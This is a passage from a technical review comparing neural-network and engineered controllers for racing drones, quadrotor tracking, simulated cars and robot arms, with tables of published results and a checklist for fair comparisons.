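The races were close. Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for an expert pilot, and its motion sensor measured movement that the pilots couldn't feel. But its camera took 30 images a second, while theirs took 120. A change in lighting could also make Swift fail. The pilots could recover from a crash, but Swift hadn't been trained to.

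Kaufmann and colleagues write that no traditional method had achieved competitive lap times, even with motion capture. The gap between autonomous drones and human pilots was much larger before 2023. In the 2019 AlphaPilot contest, the two best autonomous teams took almost twice as long as a professional pilot.

### Why the network won

Song and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning performs better because it finds better solutions to a given problem or because it can work on a problem closer to the real one.

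A network trained with reinforcement learning to track the planned trajectory, using exactly the cost function of the model predictive controller, tracked it worse than the controller did. Both reached the best lap time of about 4.9 seconds in the simple model, and both failed with realistic aerodynamics. Reinforcement learning was therefore not the better optimiser.

To test the effect of the objective, Song and colleagues trained two networks with the same algorithm and without domain randomisation, one to track the trajectory and one to make progress towards the gates. With realistic aerodynamics, the tracking network failed and the progress network passed every gate. The progress network also flew nearer the middle of the gates, which left room for error. They conclude that the progress network won because it optimised a better objective.

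Both controllers in this experiment were neural networks, so the tracking network's failure came from its training goal and not from a readable form. A program with adjustable numbers can also be tuned directly for gate progress, for example with the random search that Mania and colleagues used on simulated robots. In the performance split, at least part of the engineered stack's loss therefore looks like search gap.

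Gate progress is only relatively direct, though. Song and colleagues list it, like the other two objectives, as a stand-in for lap time. It differs from them in prescribing less about the route. Contouring control prescribes less than trajectory tracking, and it also performed better on the real drone, with a 50% success rate compared with 0%.

*Race to Recovery* (2026) describes the first policy to beat human lap times in the car racing game Gran Turismo. The policy was rewarded for progress along the track's centreline and penalised for hitting walls, which is essentially the objective of contouring control. If the objectives were so similar, some of the network's advantage must have come from something else, such as a longer planning horizon or better preparation for the car's real behaviour.

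#### Errors in the model

Kaufmann and colleagues tested in simulation whether training a network to make progress through the gates is enough to make it robust. They compared Swift with a network trained in an idealised simulator, a network trained with domain randomisation, and a planner with predictive control. All four completed the course when the physics was idealised and the position estimate exact, and the planner was fastest. When the researchers made either the aerodynamics or the position estimate realistic, none of the three alternatives to Swift could complete a lap.

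So a network can be as fragile as a planner. This result is hard to reconcile with that of Song and colleagues, whose progress network handled realistic aerodynamics without randomisation. They measured their drone carefully and included its delay in training, which may explain the difference.

Swift succeeded because Kaufmann and colleagues measured its errors in real flight, added them to the simulator and continued the training there. They flew it for about 50 seconds on the real track and recorded how far the position estimate drifted and how the real accelerations differed from the simulated ones. When they gave the other methods the same position errors, all of them improved, but only Swift completed the track reliably. The planner's improvement suggests that engineered controllers lose performance partly because nobody has tuned them on realistic errors.

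A drone flying at 30 metres per second moves 1.2 metres during a 40-millisecond delay. Song and colleagues trained their network with the measured delay, which they list among the effects a planned trajectory can fail to account for. In *On Your Own*, Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) gave a predictive controller a small program that estimates where the drone will be when the command takes effect, a change they call crucial. The program needs only a few lines of physics and no neural network.

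#### Domain randomisation

All the successful systems had some way of accounting for the difference between the simulator and the real drone, but not all of them randomised the physics in training. Swift's training used measured errors and did not vary the drone's physics. Song and colleagues varied the drag and the relation between command and thrust. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) varied almost every physical quantity by 40% or 50% for most of its networks.

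Randomisation also reduces speed. Bahnam and colleagues trained six networks for one race and named each after its best time in seconds. They varied the top speed of the motors by 15% for M16, the fastest network, and by 40% for M23, the most reliable, which completed 88.4% of 43 flights. The two networks also had different rewards, so randomisation explains only some of the seven-second difference between their best times.

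#### Limited onboard computing

The predictive controller tracked the trajectory better than the network did, so a shortage of computing power did not make it a poor tracker. The shortage instead forced engineers to plan the race beforehand and replace the real goal with a path. If an onboard computer could re-plan the entire race a hundred times a second, it would need neither a path nor a tracker. The network's better objective is therefore closely linked to its faster computation. Its optimisation happens before the race, in 10 minutes for Song and colleagues and 50 minutes for Swift's main training run, and each command then needs only tens of thousands of multiplications.

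Bahnam and colleagues' network takes this furthest. It has three layers of 64 neurons and runs 500 times a second on the drone's flight controller, a small 32-bit processor. At 100 km/h, the drone moves less than 6 cm between commands.

### Races without motion capture

MonoRace won the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League's drone contest in April 2025. The organisers supplied the drones, allowed only one camera and a motion sensor, and banned external tracking. The drones flew two laps of a course with 11 gates, each with a 1.5-metre opening. MonoRace's best time was 16.56 seconds, and it reached up to 100 km/h. In the first autonomous contest, in 2016, the top speed was about 2 km/h.

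MonoRace then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. The official results list no finishing time for any of its opponents, and none for MonoRace in the final, so these wins reflect survival more than speed. A better comparison of speed is MonoRace's semi-final time of 16.59 seconds against the fastest human time in the tournament, 19.14 seconds.

A team with separate planning and control modules also reached the podium in several events of the same contest. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) gives the team's top speed in the time trial as 43.2 km/h, less than half of MonoRace's. The two teams flew the same type of drone but differed in both position estimation and control, and a drone with a less certain position estimate has to fly more slowly.

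### What the networks replaced

Swift replaced the planner and the tracker with a network but kept the gate map, the geometry code, the Kalman filter and the feedback formulas for the motors. MonoRace also removed those formulas, and its network commands the motors directly. The rest of its navigation still combines a gate-finding network with an explicit model of the drone. MonoRace researcher Guido de Croon told Live Science in *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that the training did not simulate vision because the control network receives an estimate of the drone's state.

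Planners and trackers use the same kind of state estimate, so the interface gap plays little part in this contest.

The network replaced the parts that a person could inspect before a flight. A planned trajectory is a curve on a map with a speed at every point, so an engineer can check that it clears the gate posts. Song and colleagues write that designers favour the division into planning and control largely because each part's output is interpretable. With a planner and controller, an engineer can make the drone more cautious by lowering one thrust limit, whereas a network has to be retrained with a different reward or randomisation.

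Simulation makes up for some of this loss. Bahnam and colleagues found that a network's average completion time over 100 simulated flights closely matched the real one. The simulator predicted crashes less well because it left out errors in the position estimate that sometimes caused them.

None of these studies raced a short program against a network. The engineered systems used a planner that runs for hours and a solver that runs in flight, which together are far longer than the networks that beat them. Going by the layer sizes in the papers, Swift's control network has about 21,000 parameters, the network of Song and colleagues about 76,000, and MonoRace's around 10,000. These networks are unreadable, but they only map a few dozen numbers to four, a job small enough to write down. A linear policy for the drone of Song and colleagues, with 36 inputs and four outputs, would have 148 parameters.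 It would probably fly worse than the network, because the drone must react differently to a gate behind it than to one ahead, but a few linear policies with rules for switching between them might do as well as the network.

The closest evidence comes from a racing car tested only in simulation, where the program of Rajabpour and colleagues took 13% longer per lap than the network on the training track. The cautious trajectory tracker lost a similar amount, 14%, on the real drone, though for different reasons.

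### Engineered drones since 2025

The system from Bosello and colleagues at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi comes closest to making planning and tracking competitive again. It plans a time-optimal trajectory and tracks it with predictive control. The same combination crashed immediately on the real drone in tests by Song and colleagues, but this system flew fast laps using only onboard sensors.

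Bosello and colleagues changed the parts around the controller. They merged the camera's position estimate with motion-sensor readings taken 500 times a second, which made the estimate smooth enough for predictive control. They added the delay predictor, switched off the part of the controller that tries to keep gates in view, and tuned the rest to tolerate noise. They also planned for a thrust of 3.8 times the drone's weight, although the drone could produce about 7 times its weight.

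They write that the system can match professional pilots, but in their own summary of the results the drone's best lap took 5.60 seconds against the human's 5.04, and the human won the head-to-head race. Swift's best lap took 5.11 seconds, slightly faster than the best human lap of 5.19. The engineered drone was 11% slower than its human rival and kept almost half of its thrust in reserve, so it could improve if better models allowed a smaller reserve.

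On the narrower task of following a given trajectory, *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller performance gap between formulas and neural networks than earlier studies had reported.

The same institute's racing team set the fastest lap at the Abu Dhabi league's next championship in January 2026. Its time was 12.032 seconds, compared with 12.832 for the Delft team that had built MonoRace, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a release from the organisers. The team then lost a best-of-nine final to the human champion MinChan Kim by five races to four, after its drone hit a gate in the last race. The organisers didn't disclose which kind of controller the team used, so it's unclear whether the fastest lap was a win for predictive control.

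Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, reports that about 3,000 teams entered the AI Grand Prix, a contest organised by the American defence company Anduril in which all teams fly the same drone. Training on a known track gave no advantage in the California semi-final, because nobody knew in advance exactly where the gates would be. The drone of the Czech team Remānguys looked for one gate, flew through it carefully and only then looked for the next. A Kazakh team's drone flew at full speed into the frame of the first gate. The Czech team came ninth of 15 and qualified for the final in Ohio, which had not yet taken place when Brejlová wrote.

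## Unequal comparisons between program and neural controllers

Researchers who compare controllers in a laboratory decide how long to tune each one, what information it receives and where to test it. These choices can create or hide a performance gap, whereas a drone race at least gives every controller the same course and clock.

Two groups have repeated earlier comparisons under more equal conditions. Kunapuli and colleagues found that studies of quadrotors (drones with four propellers) had overstated the advantage of neural networks, while Rajabpour and colleagues found that studies of unfamiliar test conditions had overstated the advantage of programs.

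### A flight controller with eight gains

Kunapuli and colleagues compared networks with the geometric controller, a standard set of formulas for making a quadrotor follow a path. The propellers push only along the drone's own upward axis, so the drone has to tilt to move sideways. The controller works out the push first and then the tilt:

```
wanted push  = gravity compensation + path's acceleration
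               + Kp * (position error) + Kv * (velocity error)
wanted tilt  = the tilt that points the propellers along the wanted push
turning      = Kr * (tilt error) + Kw * (turning-rate error)
               + a term for how the wanted tilt is changing
```

If Kp is 10 and the drone is 10 cm to the left of its path, the first line sets a target acceleration of 1 metre per second squared to the right, which takes a tilt of about 6 degrees. Each of the four gains has a value for each of three axes, 12 in all. The drone steers equally well forwards and sideways, so Kunapuli and colleagues use the same values for both axes, leaving eight to tune. Their network has three layers of 256 neurons and about 138,000 parameters, plus a second network of similar size used only in training.

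### Three unequal conditions

The network trains on the same score that the researchers later report, while engineers usually adjust the formula's gains by hand until the flight looks good enough. Kunapuli and colleagues used one score for both controllers. The score has a maximum of 15, falls exponentially with distance from the path, and includes penalties for facing the wrong way or moving at the wrong speed. An automatic tuner tried sets of gains for the formula, using earlier results to choose the next set.

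The tuning flights can also differ. Engineers often tune a real drone while it is nearly hovering, because crashes are expensive, and then use the same gains for fast curves.

The last difference is the information each controller has about the path ahead. Many versions of the geometric controller leave out the path's acceleration. Suppose a drone has to fly a circle with a radius of 1 metre at 2 metres per second, with Kp = 10 and Kv = 4. The circle requires an acceleration of 4 metres per second squared towards the centre. Without the acceleration term, the controller produces this acceleration only in response to an error, so the drone stays 0.4 metres from its target position. With the term, the error disappears if the drone tilts quickly enough.

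Kunapuli and colleagues list four earlier studies that compared a network with a formula of this kind. All four optimised the network, but not the formula, for the task's score. Only one of them also gave the network varied flight paths and full knowledge of the path ahead.

In the test, a drone with a rigid arm had to move the arm's tip along looping curves. Several versions of both controllers were trained or tuned to measure each effect. A controller that "knows the path" receives the next ten points.

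| Controller | Tuned or trained on | Knows the path | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, tuned by hand | curves | yes | 13.49 |
| Formula, tuned automatically | hovering | yes | 13.70 |
| Formula, tuned automatically | curves | yes | 13.79 |
| Formula, tuned automatically | curves | no | 11.94 |
| Network | curves | yes | 13.62 |
| Network | hovering | yes | 13.49 |
| Network | curves | no | 11.56 |

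Kunapuli and colleagues write that each of the three differences can make a comparison misleading, but here one mattered far more than the others. The formula lost 0.3 points from hand tuning, 0.1 from tuning on the wrong flights, and 1.85 from not being given the path. It leads the network by 0.2 points when both are given the path, but trails by about 1.7 when only the network is. Hand tuning may matter more in other studies, since the people who tuned this formula by hand were trying to make it a strong competitor.

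### Results after the correction

With all three conditions equal, Kunapuli and colleagues compared the best version of each controller over 1,000 simulated flights.

| | Plain quadrotor, network | Plain quadrotor, formula | Drone with arm, network | Drone with arm, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 14.20 | 13.45 | 13.62 | 13.79 |
| Position error (m) | 0.119 | 0.158 | 0.118 | 0.136 |
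| Heading error (radians) | 0.274 | 0.483 | 0.487 | 0.405 |

The paper's conclusion that the geometric controller outscores the network holds only for the drone with an arm, and only by about 1%. On the plain quadrotor, the geometric controller scored about 5% lower than the network. The two are close to parity, with a much smaller gap than the earlier studies suggested.

The position errors don't show how differently the two controllers recover from a disturbance. The network returns towards the path faster but settles slightly beside it, while the formula returns more slowly and its error goes to zero. The length of the test flight therefore affects which one looks better. In an invented example, suppose the formula's error starts at 1 metre and shrinks as e^(−2t), while the network's shrinks as e^(−4t) but levels off at 3 cm. The network's average error is then smaller on flights shorter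 than about eight seconds, and the formula's is smaller on longer ones.

The network's quicker recovery matters when time is short. Kunapuli and colleagues had the drone with an arm catch thrown balls, using controllers optimised for hovering from a random starting position. One network received the position of the arm's tip, and the other received the position of the drone's centre of mass, as the formula does.

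| Time until the catch | Network, sees the arm's tip | Network, sees the centre of mass | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 s | 65% | 72% | 30% |
| 1.09 s | 100% | 75% | 37% |
| 1.53 s | 100% | 85% | 49% |
| 1.99 s | 99% | 94% | 97% |

The network in the middle column has the same interface as the formula. With 0.79 seconds of warning, it still caught 72% of the balls while the formula caught 30%, so the formula's observations don't explain the difference. A tuner can search eight gains fairly thoroughly, so the search gap is probably small too. Most of the loss seems to come from the formula's structure, since it first decides on a push and then waits for the drone to tilt. This formula has a representation gap, but another short program might not, such as one that plans the fastest tilt to the catching point.

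### Wrong masses and slow motors

The first simulations treated the drone as a rigid body whose motors respond instantly. When Kunapuli and colleagues added motor lag and limits on thrust, the network trained on the simple physics scored 2.9 out of 15, probably because it had learned to switch the motors between extremes, which real motors can't follow. The formula tuned on the simple physics still scored 12.7. A network trained with the realistic motors reached 13.1, slightly more than either version of the formula. The choice therefore makes little difference to a developer who has a good motor model, but the formula is much safer without one.

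Uncertainty about the drone itself has the opposite effect. Kunapuli and colleagues varied the mass, inertia and thrust-to-weight ratio, and applied domain randomisation to both controllers. The best network scored 13.6 and the best formula scored 12.2, about 10% less. On their project website, they write that the formula copes better with randomisation, but the scores in the paper show the reverse.

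Part of the reason is that the formula calculates thrust from the mass the engineer entered, so it avoids a lasting offset only when its model is right. If the real drone is heavier by a fraction c, it sinks until the position error adds the missing thrust, at an error of c·g/Kp, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. With Kp = 10, a drone 10% heavier than the entered mass hovers about 10 cm too low for as long as it flies.

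The standard remedy is an integral term, which adds up past errors and pushes harder the longer an error lasts. Kunapuli and colleagues tested this term only in a controller without knowledge of the path, which did worse than a controller with neither. Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026), in *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons*, simulated flights with random masses and a steady six-second push, as from wind. A geometric controller without an integral term had an average error of 0.34 metres, and a similar controller with one (a PID controller) had 0.23. The fairest comparison for the network under uncertain physics would be a controller with both an integral term and knowledge of the path, but neither study tested one against a network.

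*TACO* (2025) adjusts a geometric controller's gains to suit the upcoming stretch of path, so a controller with one set of gains for all flights performs below the best its formula can achieve.

In *Robust Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026) found that a neural network followed figure-eights on real drones more accurately than a conventional PID controller, especially at high speed. Leaving the path's acceleration out of a formula reduces its accuracy most on fast curves, so how much of the advantage comes from using a network depends on whether the PID controller received that acceleration.

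### How much tuning alone can change

Dao and colleagues compared explicit controllers with one another and tested no networks, so their results show how much tuning can change a result when all the controllers are of the same kind. They tried each controller with its original setting and 11 others, then picked the best on separate practice flights. The table gives the average distance from the path over 50 test flights.

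| Controller | Original setting | Best of 12 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Linear quadratic regulator | 0.300 m | 0.238 m |
| PID | 0.372 m | 0.226 m |
| Linear model predictive control | 0.396 m | 0.377 m |
| Sliding-mode control | 1.105 m | 0.115 m |

Sliding-mode control, which uses a strong but capped push to drive the error towards zero along a chosen course, went from last to first after tuning. A network with an error of 0.3 metres would look almost four times as accurate as the original version but less than half as accurate as the tuned one.

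Dao and colleagues gave each controller the same number of trials, but the tuning was still unequal because they let one of the sliding-mode gains vary over a wider range than the others. When they restricted that gain to the common range and used 50 new flights, sliding-mode control was no better than PID (0.228 metres against 0.231). Raising the number of trials to 48 didn't change the order of the controllers, so the range mattered more than the number of trials.

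Knowing the upcoming path also helped tuned predictive control on the new flights, reducing its error from 0.37 to 0.27 metres. Predictive controllers normally receive this information.

Leaving out calculation time can make an engineered controller look better than it is. A simulator usually waits for a predictive controller to finish calculating, but a real drone keeps flying. Dao and colleagues recorded the calculation times during a sudden jump to a new position and then repeated the flights with those delays. Four versions of the controller had completed the flight before the delays were added. With the delays, three failed on a desktop computer, and all four failed on a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer. Capping the solver at 100 steps per calculation fixed all four on the Raspberry Pi.

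Even 50 test flights can miss rare failures. The original sliding-mode controller completed all 50 of its first flights, then failed two of the 50 new ones.

### Racing tracks the controller has never seen

The claim that programs cope better with unfamiliar conditions comes from a few influential benchmarks. In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Verma and colleagues reported that neural policies in the TORCS racing simulator crashed significantly more often than programs on tracks not used in training, but that the programs' generalisation also left much room for improvement.

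Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs' caution explained the difference, and one of the published programs makes this plausible. It uses the accelerator to bring the engine speed towards 0.44 on the simulator's scale when the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and towards 0.40 otherwise. It has no rule for going faster on a long straight, so it doesn't learn to drive at speeds that would be too fast for a sharp bend.

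Their fix was to change one number, β, in the network's reward:

reward = V · (β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|)

V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is its distance from the centre line. Speed earns points only while the bracket is positive. For a car on the centre line, the angle must be below 45 degrees when β is 1 and below 27 degrees when β is 0.5, so the second setting makes it less worthwhile to turn sharply into a bend.

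They repeated the test with a harder training track, Aalborg. Times are minutes and seconds per lap.

| Track | Program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 (new) | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 |

The cautious networks finished both new tracks and were faster than the program on all three. So a network doesn't need to drive as slowly as the program to cope with new tracks. However, only 4 of the 15 training runs produced a network that could complete Aalborg. Those four generalised perfectly, but the table leaves out the other 11. Those 11 failures matter less than failures that appear only on a new track, because a developer can see them on the training track and discard the runs. Some of the networks trained on the easier track did fail only on a new track.

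The comparison is also unequal in the number of runs. Rajabpour and colleagues trained up to 30 networks per track, while the program's results come from three runs in the older study, which nobody repeated.

### Larger grids and tighter parking spaces

Karel is a simulated robot on a grid. A Karel program can check only a few facts, such as whether the cell ahead is free and whether there is a marker underfoot. In the earlier study, programs and networks learned tasks on grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 cells and were then tested on grids of 100 × 100. The network that received the whole grid as input failed on all five tasks at 100 × 100.

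Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network the same few facts as the program, plus the network's own last action. With the last action, the network can distinguish some situations that would otherwise look identical. For example, a robot on a staircase observes the same free and blocked cells whether it is going up or down.

| Task, on the large grid | Program | Network, sees the whole grid | Network, sees local facts and its last action |
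|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Top off markers | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Mark four corners | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvest markers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The network performed much better when its input was limited to nearby cells. Removing information can't raise the best possible return, so the improvement must come from training. With only nearby cells as input, a network can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size, whereas a network given the whole grid can rely on details of the small training grids. No controller succeeded at harvesting on the large grid.

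The re-test probably understates how well the programs can perform. Rajabpour and colleagues searched over up to 216 combinations of training settings for the network, but took the program's scores from the 2021 study that introduced the search method, LEAPS. LEAPS searches a learned map on which similar programs lie close together. Carvalho (2024) found that hill climbing, a much simpler method, significantly outperforms LEAPS. Hill climbing repeatedly makes a small change to a program and keeps it if the return improves. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024) explains that program spaces are very large and often discontinuous, so the quality of the search method matters. The low program scores on the third and fourth tasks may therefore reflect a weak search.

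In the Parking benchmark, a car has to leave a space between two parked cars, and the test spaces are tighter than the training spaces. The program is a small state machine that alternates between modes such as "forwards, steering left" and "backwards, steering right", with a threshold for each change of mode.

| | Program (30 runs) | Network (15 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, training spaces | 26% | 86% |
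| Success rate, tighter spaces | 16% | 18% |
| Runs that solved all 100 training starts | 2 | 6 |
| Runs that solved all 100 tighter starts | 2 | 0 |

Programs and neural networks both did badly in tight spaces, and which did better depends on the measure. Their average success there was level. But the two programs that mastered the training spaces also mastered the tight ones, so a developer could have picked them out beforehand, whereas none of the six networks that mastered the training spaces did the same. The evidence for this advantage is thin, because even if networks mastered the tight spaces as often as programs, there would be about a 36% chance that none of 15 network runs did so.

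The 2026 conference version, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, concludes that networks can match or exceed programs on all three benchmarks. The evidence supports this better for TORCS and Karel than for Parking, where the preprint concluded that programs generalised slightly better.

Researchers now also train networks explicitly to handle changed conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, 2026) describes a single racing policy that adapts to vehicles it never trained with, without being given the vehicle's identity. The networks in the original program studies had no such training, so their crashes are poor evidence of what current networks can do.

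### Tasks that need a stack or a queue

In the conference version's terms, a policy that works in unfamiliar conditions has to be both expressible and discoverable. The small languages in the benchmarks above can express roughly the same policies as a network, so those benchmarks don't distinguish programs from networks. Programs should keep an advantage where the task needs something that a language offers and a network struggles to learn. Rajabpour and colleagues give the examples of stacks and queues, lists that release the newest or the oldest item first.

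Their example is a maze with corridors two cells wide, so that following a wall no longer works. They had a language model write and revise Python programs for it. After 21 rounds, it arrived at breadth-first search, which works like this:

1. Put the robot's cell in a queue.
2. Take the oldest cell out of the queue and add all its free neighbours that the search hasn't visited, each with the path that leads to it.
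3. Repeat until the goal comes out. Its path is a shortest one.

The program's few lines solve a maze of any size, and it scored 1.00 on both the 20 × 20 training mazes and the 100 × 100 test mazes. Neural policies with memory averaged 0.09 and 0.11.

This test repeats the mistake that Rajabpour and colleagues criticise. The program reads every wall and the goal's position from the simulator before the robot moves, while the network has only local observations. The program needs the full map because breadth-first search jumps between distant cells, which a robot walking through an unknown maze can't do. A program with only local observations would have to explore, using a stack to remember the way back. The result shows that a language model can find a textbook algorithm, but not how well a network would perform with the whole map.

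Work on language models gives better support for the general idea. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained models to find shortest paths. The models coped well with new maps but consistently failed when the paths became longer. A program that searches with a queue doesn't have this weakness, since a longer path only means repeating the same step more times. This suggests that programs have an advantage in robot tasks with long chains of steps, such as route planning, but no particular advantage in balancing or tracking.

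### A checklist for comparisons

Five checks would have caught most of the problems above.

- Equal tuning effort: the same score to optimise, the same number of trials and comparable search ranges, for current versions of both methods.
- Equal information: the same measurements, and the same knowledge of what comes next.
- Perturbed tests: changed physics or surroundings, and realistic computing delays.
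- Several seeds: repeated training and repeated program search, with the failed runs in the count.
- Reported program size, since a program can buy performance by growing.

| Check | Quadrotor tracking (Kunapuli and colleagues) | Unfamiliar conditions (Rajabpour and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tuning effort | Yes, one score and automatic tuning for both | No, new networks against older program scores on TORCS and Karel |
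| Equal information | Yes, both receive the next ten points of the path | Yes on Karel, apart from the network's last action; no on the wide maze |
| Perturbed tests | Yes, but only in simulation and mostly without computing delays | Yes, new tracks, larger grids and tighter spaces |
| Several seeds | 1,000 test flights, but the reported spread is across flights, not repeated training | 15 to 30 networks per task, against 3 program runs on TORCS, 5 on Karel, 30 on Parking and 1 on the wide maze |
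| Program size | Yes, eight gains in a handful of equations | Example programs, but no sizes beside the scores |

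## Designs that combine programs with neural networks

One controller can contain both a program and a neural network. Engineers combine them in four main ways, which differ in what the network controls and what a person can check before the robot moves.

| Design | What the network receives | What the network outputs | What a person can read in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program calls learned skills | camera images and a short instruction from the program | motions for one part of the task | the order of steps, the checks and the retries |
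| The network corrects a program | measurements, often with the program's command or plan | a limited correction, a set of gains, or the joint movements that follow the plan | the program or plan, and any limit on the correction |
| A verified backup can take over | any sensors | the whole command | the safety check and the backup controller |
| The program helps only in training | any sensors | the whole command | the reward or training rules, but nothing in the finished controller |

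Controllers that combine a program with a neural network can achieve higher returns than `J_program`, the best return of any program within a readability budget, because they aren't restricted to such programs. The network recovers some of the return lost by using a program, but it makes part of the controller unreadable.

### Programs that call learned skills

According to the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), combining programs with neural networks lets people inspect and verify the code, while a vision-language-action model (VLA) handles the contact-rich parts that are hard to specify. In *Harness VLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model directs a robot arm through six ordinary functions, such as "move to this point" and "release", and a seventh that runs a VLA in short bursts.

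1. The language model locates the object with a depth camera and moves the gripper close to it.
2. It calls the VLA with a short instruction, and the VLA closes the gripper on the object.
3. It checks the result. If the gripper is empty, it moves the arm back and tries again.
4. It carries the object to its destination with the ordinary functions.

The second step works better than running the VLA from the start, because the arm begins the grasp from a position resembling the VLA's training data. With the same VLA, success rose from 50.0% to 82.4% on LIBERO-PRO, the household tasks with moved objects and changed instructions, and from 30.0% to 57.2% on the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa365. On the unmodified household tasks it hardly changed (95.3% to 96.0%). The 32-point gain over the same VLA on LIBERO-PRO is a fairer measure than the paper's headline gain of 38.6 points, which compares the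 system with a rival whose average covers only six of the eight groups of tests.

Before the tests, the language model practised each task on one layout and saved a sequence of calls that worked. In one group of tasks with swapped objects, it succeeded in 87% of episodes with these saved sequences and in 31% without them. Both conditions used the same functions and VLA, so at least 56 points of the loss without saved sequences came from poor search for calls that worked.

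A language model still chooses every step during the run, so nobody can read the full plan beforehand. Zhang and colleagues also tested fixed task cards, which list the calls in order and use a model only to locate the objects. The cards succeeded in 72.6% of 800 LIBERO-PRO episodes. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best card for each task using the same episodes they report.

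#### Code frozen before the test

*Toward Agentic Robotics* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed code with a VLA on the same tasks, which earlier work on camera-based scripts did not do. A language model writes a Python controller, usually tries it on ten practice episodes and revises it for eight rounds. An automatic check accepts a revision only if more practice episodes succeed and at most two previously solved ones fail. The researchers then freeze the code, which runs on new episodes without calling the language model. The code can call ordinary motion functions, a VLA and networks that find objects.

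The table shows success rates in simulation for code written by Claude Opus 5.5. The last column gives the share of successful episodes in which the VLA moved the robot at all.

| Tasks | VLA alone | Frozen code | Successes that used the VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, unmodified | 97.2% | 96.1% | 100% |
| RoboCasa365, robot stays in place | 29.1% | 37.6% | 84% |
| LIBERO-PRO | 58.6% | 95.4% | 59% |
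| RoboCasa365, robot drives around | 6.2% | 28.8% | 47% |
| RoboMME | 50.0% | 89.7% | 0% |

RoboMME tests memory, such as remembering where someone hid an object. The frozen code solved these tasks with ordinary motion functions and outperformed the VLA by 40 points. A person can read everything that controls the arm except the networks that find objects. But the check on revisions measures success, not length, so the code has no readability limit.

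Lai and colleagues measured what the VLA contributes by having language models write new code for each of 320 LIBERO-PRO episodes, with and without access to the VLA. The VLA alone solved 28.4%.

| Functions the code could call | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary motions | 10.6% | 33.8% | 56.9% |
| Ordinary motions and the VLA | 36.2% | 39.4% | 48.4% |

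The VLA helped the weakest model most and lowered the success rate of the strongest, Opus, by 8 points. An extra function can't lower the best possible return, so Opus lost those points by calling the VLA where its own code would have done better. After eight rounds of revision with both kinds of function, Opus's code succeeded in 96.2% of the same 320 episodes. At least 47 points of its earlier loss therefore came from the search gap, and all remaining losses total less than 4 points. The eight rounds took about 1.1 to 1.5 hours per task on one graphics processor.

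A VLA can also reduce the interface gap. Code that moves the gripper to a calculated point needs an accurate distance measurement. When Lai and colleagues replaced the depth camera with distances estimated from ordinary images, code without a VLA lost far more performance than code that called one, because a VLA corrects its motion as new images arrive.

#### Checks and plans around a VLA

In *RoboDuo* (2026), a program runs a VLA on the whole task, and a judge checks the result. If the check fails, the program calls a second VLA, trained on single steps, to recover. Average success rose from 32.1% to 39.3% with a small language model trained to write these programs and judge the results. With GPT-6 Astra in both roles, average success was 41.5%, or 43.0% when GPT-6 Astra could also add ordinary motions. The judge is a neural network, so a person can read when the program checks the result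 but not how the judge produces its answer.

*NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the plan inside the neural policy. One part of the network turns the instruction into a list of steps, tracks the current step, and passes it to the VLA as its instruction. The success rate rose from 71.2% to 76.5% on LIBERO and from 40% to 60% on a real robot. A person can follow the plan while the robot works, but the plan doesn't limit how the arm moves.

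### Networks that correct a program

Residual reinforcement learning keeps a fixed controller and trains a network to adjust its commands, as *REFINEPPO* (2026) explains in its review of the method:

```
u = u_program + u_network,    with |u_network| <= b
```

The robot carries out the sum of the program's output and the network's output, and training changes only the network. If the network's output starts near zero, the robot initially performs about as well as the program alone, instead of moving randomly.

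The limit b determines how much of the controller the program still explains. *SPAR* (2026) argues that a tight limit helps training because the algorithm has to search only a small region around the original command. For an arm with seven joints, limiting each correction to a fifth of the joint's range leaves about 1/78,000 of the possible commands, but the best command may lie outside that region. The original controller in *SPAR* is a trained policy, so this argument is about search, not readability.

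Programs are convenient as the fixed part because they usually give the same command in the same situation. *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) tested the effect of this predictability on a simulated lifting task. When the original policy chose its actions partly at random, the method learned well only if the part that judges actions received the complete command. With a predictable original policy, that part needed only the correction.

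#### Choosing the limit

The drone formula can illustrate the effect of the limit, though this calculation doesn't come from the cited papers. With a gain of 10 on position and 4 on velocity, a drone 10% heavier than its entered mass hovers 9.8 cm too low. A network can add the missing upward push of 0.98 metres per second squared if the limit is at least that high. But a badly trained network can also push a correctly modelled drone off its position. If the drone tilts instantly, the worst-timed pushes can cause an error of at most about 0.117·b metres, where b is the limit in metres per second squared.

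| Limit b (m/s²) | Height error left on the heavy drone | Largest error the network can cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8 cm | 0 |
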